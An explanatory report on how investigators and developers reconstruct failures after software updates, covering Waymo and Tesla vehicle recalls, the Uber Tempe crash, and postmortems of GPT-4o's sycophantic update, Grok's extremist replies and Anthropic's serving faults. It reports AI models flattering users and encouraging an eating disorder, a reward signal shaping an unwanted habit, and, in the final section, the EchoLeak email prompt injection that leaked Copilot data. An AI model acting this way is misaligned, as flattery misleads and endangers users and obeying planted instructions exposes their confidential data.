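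Other incidents may have had a different cause. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's buses, said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that some of the cars did not stop before approaching the bus. Waymo's explanation concerns cars that had stopped for a bus, or were stopping, and then set off again. A car that never began to stop would have had another problem, which the recall did not describe. To check for a second fault, an investigator would need the software version and the logs for each of the 19 cars.

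On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo about Austin's letter and asked whether, if the company had made a fix, it planned to "file a recall for the fix" (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo filed its recall 16 days later. NHTSA had asked Tesla much the same question in 2021 about its emergency-light update.

In its letter of 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo for its software versions and a log of changes, much as it had asked Tesla for information about its remote-parking feature. It also asked when Waymo had withdrawn each earlier version and how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, a count that would let it calculate how often the cars failed.

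NHTSA's most useful request may have been for video showing each car's planned path alongside the movements it had predicted for other road users. If Waymo's explanation is right, the videos from before the hotfix should show some sign that the software expected the bus, or another priority vehicle, to need the space the car was in. NHTSA could look for this without running the old software, which Waymo's cars had stopped using on the road 16 days before the agency sent its letter. But the videos could not show whether the same car would have waited with the older predictions.

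### Violations after the hotfix

For violations from 17 November onwards, the date alone is enough to tell that the car had the corrected software or a later version. The violations continued. On 1 December a Waymo passed a bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, according to a district official quoted in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

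In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists further violations after the test, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, by which time Austin's total had reached 24. A car park lacks some things that may matter on a real street, such as impatient drivers.

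On 12 January, a Waymo passed a school bus after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. Five human drivers also passed the bus. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the Waymo was coming towards the bus on a road with two lanes in each direction, and was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus on its own side of the road, and a fourth passed it while the Waymo waited for the assistant's answer. When the Waymo set off, the fifth, who was behind it, followed.

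Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reported that the passing traffic had prompted the Waymo's query. The NTSB gives the order of events but does not say that the traffic prompted the query.

The January failure had a different cause from the earlier ones, though to the children on the pavement it would have looked much the same, as a car stopping for the bus and then driving past it. In the recalled fault, the software had calculated that the car should get out of the way. In January, the car waited and sent a request for help, and a person gave the wrong answer. Correcting the software's priorities would not have prevented that, and an investigator who assumed that the hotfix had failed would have looked for the cause in the software rather than in the person's answer.

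The software may still have contributed. The system needed an assistant's input even though the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out in clear daylight, and it relied on a one-word answer. Waymo could change the software to improve either behavior, or it could retrain its assistants or give them a better view of the scene.

The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January 2026. It can recommend changes but cannot order a recall, and Koopman expects its final report to take 12 to 24 months. It is also investigating a 14 January event involving a bus on a special-needs route, and has since added one from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

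### What the recall query can establish

NHTSA opened RQ26006, its recall query into the school-bus remedy, on 6 November 2026, announced it three days later and closed the earlier evaluation. The agency plans to assess the remedy and determine what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy, but the agency has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The public summary lists only eight citations from Austin.

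Most of the incidents could have come after the remedy even if they became less frequent. The faulty software was on most of the fleet for about two months, while almost a year had passed since the remedy by the time NHTSA opened the query. To use invented numbers, if there were 20 incidents in the two months before the remedy and 30 in the ten months after it, most would have come afterwards, even though the monthly rate fell from ten to three. People were also watching for violations after the remedy, so they probably missed fewer.

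Still, the later incidents show that the remedy did not stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses, which was the problem the public cared about. NHTSA may find that Waymo corrected the fault it described and that the later incidents had other causes, such as mistakes by remote assistants. If so, the remedy worked as designed, but Waymo defined the defect too narrowly.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools are closed for part of that period and a car gets a citation only if someone catches it. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its school buses, but Koopman notes that reports in Atlanta depend on people who happen to be watching.

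The reply also doesn't answer the question about the recall. If Waymo has kept improving the software, a clean record since March is evidence about the later releases. To judge the remedy that Waymo reported in December 2025, NHTSA needs to know how the cars behaved on the releases they ran between mid-November and March.

None of these violations led to a reported collision. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 such passes a year. But Waymo has far fewer cars than the city has drivers, and Koopman roughly estimates that its cars did perhaps ten times worse than people. Waymo's Safety Board looked at the rates for human drivers before deciding on the recall, but the recall report doesn't include those rates.

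### Restricting the cars first

In its letter of 20 November, Austin's school district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company thought its recent changes were sufficient.

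The district's request would have stopped Waymo from operating for more than eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours, with no clear end date. A pause during only the 13 days of the rollout would have been much less disruptive, and would probably have prevented most of the violations that nobody outside Waymo can now assign to a software version. Waymo also had less drastic options. Koopman suggests that it could have put safety drivers in the cars, or used bus-tracking software to keep them away from school buses.

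In two recalls in 2026, Waymo did restrict its cars before it had a final remedy. On 20 April an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo tightened the weather limits on its cars' operation and updated their maps that same day. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). Waymo was still working on the final remedy when NHTSA sent the letter on 11 May.

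The other recall concerned freeway construction zones and covered 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Waymo's chronology for this recall begins on 20 April, when its Field Safety Committee started a series of review meetings. Waymo restricted freeway driving about a month later.

Restricting the cars first is better for an investigation than a quick hotfix, because the driving software that failed can stay in use on other roads while engineers look for the cause. But it still changes part of the system. After the flood, for instance, Waymo changed the maps immediately, so an investigator would also need the old map, as with the Phoenix pole crash.

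This approach also works best when the danger depends on the place or the weather. Waymo can keep its cars off freeways and still run a taxi service, but school buses stop on ordinary streets all over a city, so they are harder to avoid.

Waymo's cars continued to drive into closed freeway lanes after the June update, and in November 2026 the company filed another recall. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) counts 11 such entries and reports that Waymo did not yet have a final fix. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo filed a second recall that day because its cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The company had reportedly already installed an update for that fault (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*).

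## Crash reconstructions: testing old events against new software

Recall files describe patterns across a fleet. Investigators reconstruct a single crash from the damage, the marks on the road and the data the car recorded. Carmakers sometimes also run the recorded data through newer software to see whether the car would have behaved better.

### What the car records

Most modern cars have an event data recorder, usually inside the computer that controls the airbags. It stores a few seconds of speed, braking and similar measurements from around the time of a crash. An investigator can use it to establish that a car never braked, but not what the driving software had detected. For that she needs the camera images, the sensor readings and the software's own logs, which cars store elsewhere. She may also want the CAN log, which records the messages the car's computers send each other about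 functions such as steering and braking.

| Source | What it can show | What an update can do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Speed and braking in the last seconds | Normally nothing, once an airbag has deployed and the recorder has locked the record |
| CAN log | Commands to the steering, brakes and motor | May overwrite it, if the log is on a computer that receives the update |
| Camera and sensor recordings in the driving computer | What the car could see | May overwrite them, especially files already marked for deletion |
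| Copy sent to the maker | Often the same recordings and logs | Nothing directly, but the maker can delete or lose the copy |
| The driving software | How the car turned what it saw into a decision | Replaces it |

Engineers can use the recordings in two ways. In a playback, they display what the system recorded, such as which objects it had detected and where it planned to drive. In a rerun, they feed the raw sensor data into the software and let it decide again. If they use a newer version, the result is a counterfactual, showing what the car would have done with the update. A rerun needs fuller records than a playback, because a log entry such as "bicycle, 40 metres ahead" can't be used to test whether new software would have recognised the bicycle.

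### The missing snapshot in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he looked away from the road to retrieve a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked car, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla.

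After a serious crash, a Tesla's computer normally packs its data into a single file, which the company calls a snapshot, and sends it to Tesla. The company can use the snapshot to make an augmented video showing what the car's systems were detecting and planning. The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data and the video in May 2023, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). Tesla found some diagnostic logs and footage from the forward camera, but told them it had no snapshot. It had searched its indexes for the ID numbers of the car's computer and the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the file.

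The file reached Tesla within about three minutes of the crash, according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025). Once Tesla's server confirmed receipt, the car "unlinked" its own copy, which was standard practice. Unlinking a file marks its space as free without erasing the contents, so the data can survive until the computer overwrites it.

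In June 2019 an investigator from the Florida Highway Patrol took the car's Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre and asked for help reading it. The technician later attested that he had never switched the computer on, but Tesla withdrew his testimony after finding evidence that didn't fit it. In Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, explains that switching the computer on endangers the snapshot because it starts automatic processes, which can include a software update, that write to the same storage.

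The plaintiffs obtained the computer from the Highway Patrol in August 2024. An anonymous hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years recovering data from wrecked Teslas, was advising them. He recalls that Tesla suggested switching the computer on to see what it held, and that he strongly opposed it. He instead worked from a forensic copy, which reproduces everything on a memory chip, including space marked as free. Within minutes he found key data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

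He then used the data to make the augmented video that Tesla had said it couldn't produce. The video shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead. At a steady 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs also argued that separate log data, which Tesla had handed over late, would show the radar detecting the parked car from more than 350 feet away, nearly four seconds at that speed.

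Both sides said the recovered data helped them. Tesla's lawyer told the jury it proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer emphasised that the car had not warned McGee that the road was ending. The video also shows the car planning a path straight through the parked vehicle, but not why.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the snapshot and trying to destroy it. They asked the court either to enter judgment against the company without a trial or to treat Autopilot as defective. On 14 April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom refused both requests. She found too little evidence that Tesla had wilfully withheld the data or deliberately tried to destroy it. However, she found that Tesla had been negligent in failing to locate data it had possessed since the start of the litigation, and she ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' related costs, including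 lawyers' and experts' fees. Because the plaintiffs had recovered everything three months before the trial, she did not have to decide what should happen when such evidence is permanently lost.

Electrek accuses Tesla of lying throughout, which goes well beyond the court's finding. Accounts also differ on what happened to the copy on Tesla's servers. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, an Autopilot engineer testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" it, but Electrek writes that Tesla produced the untouched file from its servers in May 2025. Tesla's system normally unpacks a snapshot and spreads the contents across several servers, so the two accounts may concern different copies.

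In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay $243 million. Bloom declined to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). In July, after the case had gone to a federal appeals court, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked that court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the $200 million in punitive damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

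The plaintiffs' method may not work again. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has been tightening its controls over crash data and that he could not extract the data if the same accident happened today.

### How the NTSB explained the Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software, and an operator sat inside to supervise it. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the software version as 2018.071.3p1 and notes that Uber's other Volvos of that model were running the same system.

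Uber gave the NTSB's investigators a summary of the relevant data and, at their request, a playback of the sensor readings and the car's movements. They used these to work out what the software had concluded at each moment:

- 5.6 seconds before impact, the radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle.
- Between 5.2 and 2.7 seconds, using the lidar (a laser sensor), it switched several times between "vehicle" and "other".
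- At 2.6 seconds it changed the classification to "bicycle", which it expected first to stay still and then to travel along the next lane.
- At 1.5 seconds it detected an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it.
- At 1.2 seconds it detected a bicycle directly in the car's path, by which time steering around it was no longer possible.
- At 0.2 seconds it sounded an alert and planned to slow down.

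The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

The NTSB could explain much of this from Uber's design rules. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it repeatedly lost track of the woman's movement across the road. It also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. When it detected an emergency, it suppressed planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Even after that second, the software would not brake at full force if doing so would only reduce the impact, not prevent the collision.

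This is a good explanation, and as far as the report shows, the NTSB reached it without running the software. That was possible because Uber's logs recorded the software's intermediate outputs as well as the car's movements. The logs were less useful for explaining the classifications. The report explains what happened each time the label changed, but not what in the lidar data made the software switch between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Studying that would have required running the March version on the recorded data, perhaps with and without the bicycle.

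Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a 25 mph speed limit.

### Running the Tempe crash through newer software

By then Uber had changed its software to use an object's earlier positions even if the object's classification changed. Uber had also removed the one-second delay. The car could now brake to reduce the force of an unavoidable collision, and it could apply the brakes more abruptly. Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber's system had previously switched off, now stayed on.

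When the NTSB asked what difference the changes would have made, Uber ran the crash data through a version of the software from September 2018. It reported that this version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, when the car was about 88 metres away. The software then predicted that she would cross into the car's path, and it would have started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact.

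The report doesn't say whether the car would have stopped in time, but it very likely would have. At 45 mph a car covers about 80 metres in four seconds. Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of about 2.5 metres per second squared, roughly a third of the maximum that even the March software allowed.

The rerun is strong evidence that the newer software handled this scene better, but it covers only one scene, and Uber ran the test and reported the result itself. A rerun of a crash also can't show how often the new version brakes unnecessarily, because software that stopped for harmless objects such as plastic bags would pass too. When the NTSB asked about false alarms, Uber said it had seen no increase, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

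The result is less informative about why the March version failed, because the September version contained all the software changes above and others that the report doesn't list. Any of them, or some combination, could have produced the earlier braking.

An investigator with both versions could run a much better test. She would first run the March software on the March data. If it failed to reproduce the sequence of classifications in the original log, something would be wrong with the simulation, and the September result would be doubtful too. (AI models make this check harder because they can give different answers to the same input.) She could then make one change at a time, for example by letting the March software keep the woman's earlier positions. If that change alone made the car brake early, the result would support the NTSB's explanation. The report mentions neither step, and both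 require a working copy of the old version.

Even if the maker has kept every version, the test is also limited by the recording, which shows the road as it looked from a car that did not brake. Once the new software brakes, the simulated car is farther back than the real one was, and the recorded images no longer match its position. The woman might also have stopped or hurried across when she saw the car slowing, and a driver following too closely might have hit the Volvo from behind. After the simulated car brakes, engineers therefore have to replace the recording with assumptions about how people behave.

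Everything Uber reported had happened by the time the simulated car began to brake, so the original recording was still a fair test. With 80 metres to spare, the woman's exact response would also have mattered little. It would have mattered far more if the new software had braked only one second before the impact or swerved into another lane.

### Tesla's update for glare, fog and dust

In Tesla's reduced-visibility case, the missing reaction is the Tesla driver's. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes but relies on a person to take over when it can't cope. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and added software meant to detect when the cameras' visibility is poor and warn the driver. NHTSA calls this degradation detection.

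NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 on 17 October 2024 in response to four crashes in poor visibility. When it finished the evaluation on 18 March 2026, it had counted nine, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the collision. The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

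Tesla had started work on a correction before NHTSA opened the case. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection the next day. The dates suggest a connection, but NHTSA does not say that the crash or the report prompted the update.

Tesla then concluded that the update "may have affected 3 of the 9 incidents" if the cars had already been running it.

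This is a much weaker result than Uber's. NHTSA didn't specify in its summary how the three incidents would have been affected, such as through an earlier warning or a lower speed, and it reported no such benefit for the other six crashes. If the change was an earlier warning, investigators can't establish from a recording that it would have prevented a crash, because the driver never received one. A driver already watching the road might have braked at once, while a driver looking at a phone might have needed several seconds.

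Warnings may also be only part of the problem. When NHTSA reviewed Tesla's answers, it found further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. An update could enable the software to detect when its view is impaired, yet leave unexplained why it missed the other vehicle.

NHTSA also had trouble establishing which cars had which software. Its March summary describes the update and then a second technique, "direct photon-counting", which Tesla had said in April 2025 would stop glare from degrading the cameras' view. The summary then states that NHTSA did not know when "the update" had been deployed or which vehicles had it, but it is unclear which of the two it meant. Either way, more than twenty months after Tesla began work on the first, the agency lacked the deployment dates it would need to compare crashes in updated and older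 cars.

Even with the dates, the comparison would be unreliable. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and the agency believes Tesla may have under-reported them for part of the period. If Tesla's labelling improved at about the time it released an update, the number of recorded crashes could rise even if the cars had become safer.

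The new investigation therefore covers the updates as well as the original fault. When NHTSA (2026) opened it, the agency wrote that it would evaluate Tesla's changes to the degradation detection. On 2 July it sent Tesla 24 requests, with answers due by 12 August. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for the FSD version and firmware involved in each crash, and whether the car had the photon-counting and "Vision Failsafe Ranker" updates. Tesla must also assess whether photon-counting would have improved the car's detection and response, or explain why it can't make that assessment. The agency also wants the event data recorder files, CAN logs, video, and simulated recreations of what the driver would have seen on the car's screen.

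Some of the requests would help NHTSA judge Tesla's reruns. NHTSA asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust Tesla used to train and to test its detection software. If Tesla trained the new version on recordings of the nine crashes, or of very similar ones, then success on those crashes would be weak evidence that the software can handle others. NHTSA also asks for counts of false alarms and missed detections, and whether reducing one had increased the other.

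NHTSA has also asked Tesla why it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and what it had tested first. The change may have made matters worse, since a driver is more likely to overlook a silent yellow message than a red one with a chime. A rerun that recorded only whether the software issued an alert would not detect the change.

NHTSA is also asking about Tesla's decision to rely on cameras. In the first phase of the case, Tesla submitted an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", and the agency now wants the related emails, test records and other material. If the cars that crashed recorded no radar data, a rerun cannot show whether radar would have detected the vehicles ahead, because software can only reprocess what the sensors captured. Tesla or NHTSA would have to recreate the conditions on a test track with a radar-equipped car.

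## Developers' own accounts of harmful model behaviour and its repair

A crashed car may still hold its own copy of the data, as the plaintiffs in *Benavides* found. When a hosted AI model misbehaves, outsiders usually have only the conversations that users saved. The developer has the logs, the model, the training records and the surrounding code, so its own account, published after the repair, is normally the fullest.

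Developers' accounts draw on better evidence than anyone else has, but the developer chooses what to include, and readers can't check the account against the original system because it has since changed. Ezell and colleagues add that developers may not use the best methods for finding causes and have poor incentives to share some of what they find.

### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, ChatGPT complied with a reply that praised "the clean burn of hunger".

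OpenAI gives the dates in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old model back first and paying users later on 29 April.

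Anyone who tested ChatGPT on Monday morning would therefore probably have found it less flattering than it had been on Saturday, although the weights were the same. Users also had little reason to suspect an update, because OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it in advance.

The new model had passed OpenAI's tests. It did well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. The safety tests mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, but had no launch test for it. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. This admission is fairly credible, since a company has little reason to invent a warning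 it ignored.

OpenAI explained the cause of GPT‑4o's sycophancy twice. It first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which VentureBeat (2025) dates to 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. The software developer Simon Willison found this explanation "relatively thin". Three days later OpenAI published a longer account, which Willison (2025) compared to a good report on a service outage.

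OpenAI's second explanation involved several changes. During this stage of training, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The company called this an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change may have contributed.

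To find out which combination of changes was responsible, OpenAI could train several versions of the model, each leaving out one change, and measure how much each flatters users. It might already have had some of these versions, because it normally tests adjustments separately before combining them. OpenAI reported no such comparison in either explanation. An investigator could use a saved copy of the April weights to measure how badly that model flattered people, but would also need the training data, the reward signals and the model that OpenAI started from to learn why.

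Outsiders can check much less. They can confirm from saved conversations that the tone changed around 25 April and then changed back. They have not been able to query the April version since the rollback, and OpenAI later retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

A year later OpenAI investigated a less serious habit and found better evidence of its cause. Its models had started to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", which works out at nearly 80 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

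The Nerdy personality's playful system prompt could have explained part of this. OpenAI therefore checked the reward signal it had used to train that personality, comparing the scores for answers to the same task with and without creature words. Answers with creature words scored higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets. Mentions of creatures also rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt, which suggests that the habit had spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI rewarded it. This is good evidence, though the account includes no result for a model trained without the reward. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause.

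OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, telling GPT-5.5 to avoid goblins. It then published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so outsiders could compare the repaired system with the unrepaired one, though they still couldn't test the explanation about rewards. OpenAI could offer the command because goblins are harmless. A public command that brought back the April 2025 model's encouragement of an eating disorder would have been much harder to justify.

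### Grok and the published prompt

xAI's chatbot Grok answers questions in public on the social network X. Its run of replies about "white genocide" in South Africa lasted a few hours on 14 May 2025, and even a baseball podcast's question about a player's statistics set one off. Two days later xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" of the system prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, according to an update to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The change had told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

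xAI did not publish the wording of the change, and Neowin (2025) noted that it did not disclose who had made it. The company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, The Decoder (2025) reported. The explanation suits xAI, since it places the fault with one person who broke the rules, and nobody outside can test it.

The stated time is easier to check. Grok's replies on X are public and carry timestamps, so a run of replies on the subject from before the change would count against xAI's account. (xAI gave the time in PST although California was on daylight time, so there is an hour's doubt.)

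xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to require a review of every change and to have staff watch for bad answers around the clock. Whoever made the May change had got round the existing review, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic comments. This time outsiders could read its instructions, so reporters could find an obvious possible cause without xAI's help. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that over the 4 July weekend xAI had added a line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

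xAI gave a different cause. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, it had updated code that ran before the model, and the update had brought old, withdrawn instructions back into use. The faulty code was live for 16 hours, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). It made Grok draw directly on X users' existing posts, including extremist ones, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had earlier blamed the bot for being "too compliant to user prompts".

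These explanations could all be partly true. An investigator could separate two of them by running Grok on the same posts with the new line in the public prompt, with the code update, with both, and with neither. If Grok praised Hitler whenever the update was present, with or without the new line, xAI's explanation would look right. If it did so only when both were present, the new line would have contributed too. But xAI removed the old code and, in its words, "refactored the entire system", so the test is possible only if it kept a copy of the earlier version.

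A published prompt lets outsiders read the wording, see when the public file changed and try the same text on any version of the model they can reach. They can't confirm that xAI's servers were using that file, or that other code wasn't adding instructions to it. The July fault seems to have come from such added instructions, so someone who read the public file every day would probably have missed it. Outsiders also can't tell from the prompt whether the weights or filters changed, or which posts Grok was given when it answered.

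People could briefly have tested xAI's explanation in another way. Storyboard18 reported that they could still talk to Grok privately after the company froze its public account. If the private version had behaved normally while the public one praised Hitler, this would have suggested that the fault was in the code that handled posts on X rather than in the model's weights. The evidence would have been weaker if xAI had already removed the faulty code.

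### Anthropic's three serving faults

Users had complained for weeks that Claude's answers had got worse. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, Anthropic traced the decline to three problems in the infrastructure that runs its models. None of them involved a fault in the models' weights.

| Fault | Began in 2025 | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Worse answers to 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | Corrected from 4 September |
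| A wrong setting on Google's TPU chips | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, or obvious errors in code, from Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | Rolled back on 2 September |
| New code for choosing words triggered a compiler fault | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) | Confirmed in Haiku 3.5, suspected in Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rolled back in stages from 4 September |

The third fault was the hardest to find. For each word or part of a word, Claude calculates a probability for every possible continuation, and the serving code picks one at random from the most likely. Some steps of this process used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit numbers. As a result, different steps could rank different continuations as the most likely, and sometimes the code dropped the best one altogether.

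Anthropic had patched one form of this problem in December 2024. In August its engineers rewrote the code and removed the patch, believing they had fixed the cause. But the patch had been hiding a second fault, in a shortcut for quickly finding the most likely continuations. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together).

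An investigator who had saved the weights of Haiku 3.5 and run them on other hardware would very likely have seen normal answers. Anthropic's engineers wrote a short program that reproduces the fault, but it gives correct results on an ordinary processor. To reproduce Haiku's August failure, the investigator would have needed the same serving code, compiler and type of chip, and probably a similar load from other users. Even then the fault might not have appeared, because it depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether someone had turned on debugging tools. Anthropic couldn't reproduce it on Sonnet 4, and rolled back the code there as a precaution.

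The weights would not have helped with the first fault either. The investigator would have needed a record of which server handled each request. Once a request went to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too, so some users got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

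Customers could have checked part of Anthropic's account while the faults lasted, but not after the repair. The second and third faults affected Anthropic's own service but not the same models on Amazon's and Google's clouds. A customer who sent the same prompts many times to Anthropic and to one of those clouds, and got stray Thai characters only from Anthropic, would have had good evidence that the weights were sound.

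The compiler fault is an exception because Anthropic gave its short program to the compiler's engineers, who could confirm the fault independently, though not how many of Claude's answers it had spoiled.

Anthropic also changed its account as it learned more. On 9 September, its public notice, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two faults and stated that the second had affected Sonnet 4. Three days later the company added Opus 3 to the notice. By 17 September it had published the full account, which described three faults and said only that the compiler might have affected Sonnet 4.

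Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the work. They limit how and when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not reported, so the engineers could not simply look up the bad answers. Most users would presumably want to keep these rules.

### Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic published a similar account of the decline in Claude Code in spring 2026, with one experiment that the GPT-4o explanations lacked. A system prompt instruction of 16 April had limited Claude to 25 words between uses of its tools and, for most tasks, to 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of testing before release had found no harm. Engineers later removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a wider set of tests, and one test showed a 3 percent drop in performance, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Retraining a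 model without one reward signal takes far more computation than running it without one line of its prompt, which may be why OpenAI's account of GPT-4o stopped at a hypothesis.

The caching bug was introduced on 26 March. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once if a user left a session idle for over an hour, but it kept deleting it at every turn after that, so Claude lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Two unrelated changes hid the bug in most staff sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

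Outsiders have more evidence here than in the other cases. Anthropic published the exact wording of the bad instruction and the number of the build that fixed the caching bug, 2.1.101. Claude Code runs on users' own computers, so someone who had kept the previous build could compare the two if Anthropic's servers still accepted it and served the same model.

### EchoLeak: a repair that came before the details

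EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft repaired it before the public learned how it worked. There was a strong case for repairing it in private, because if the researchers who found it had described it first, they would have given attackers a working method. But by the time other people could study the flaw, they only had access to the repaired Copilot.

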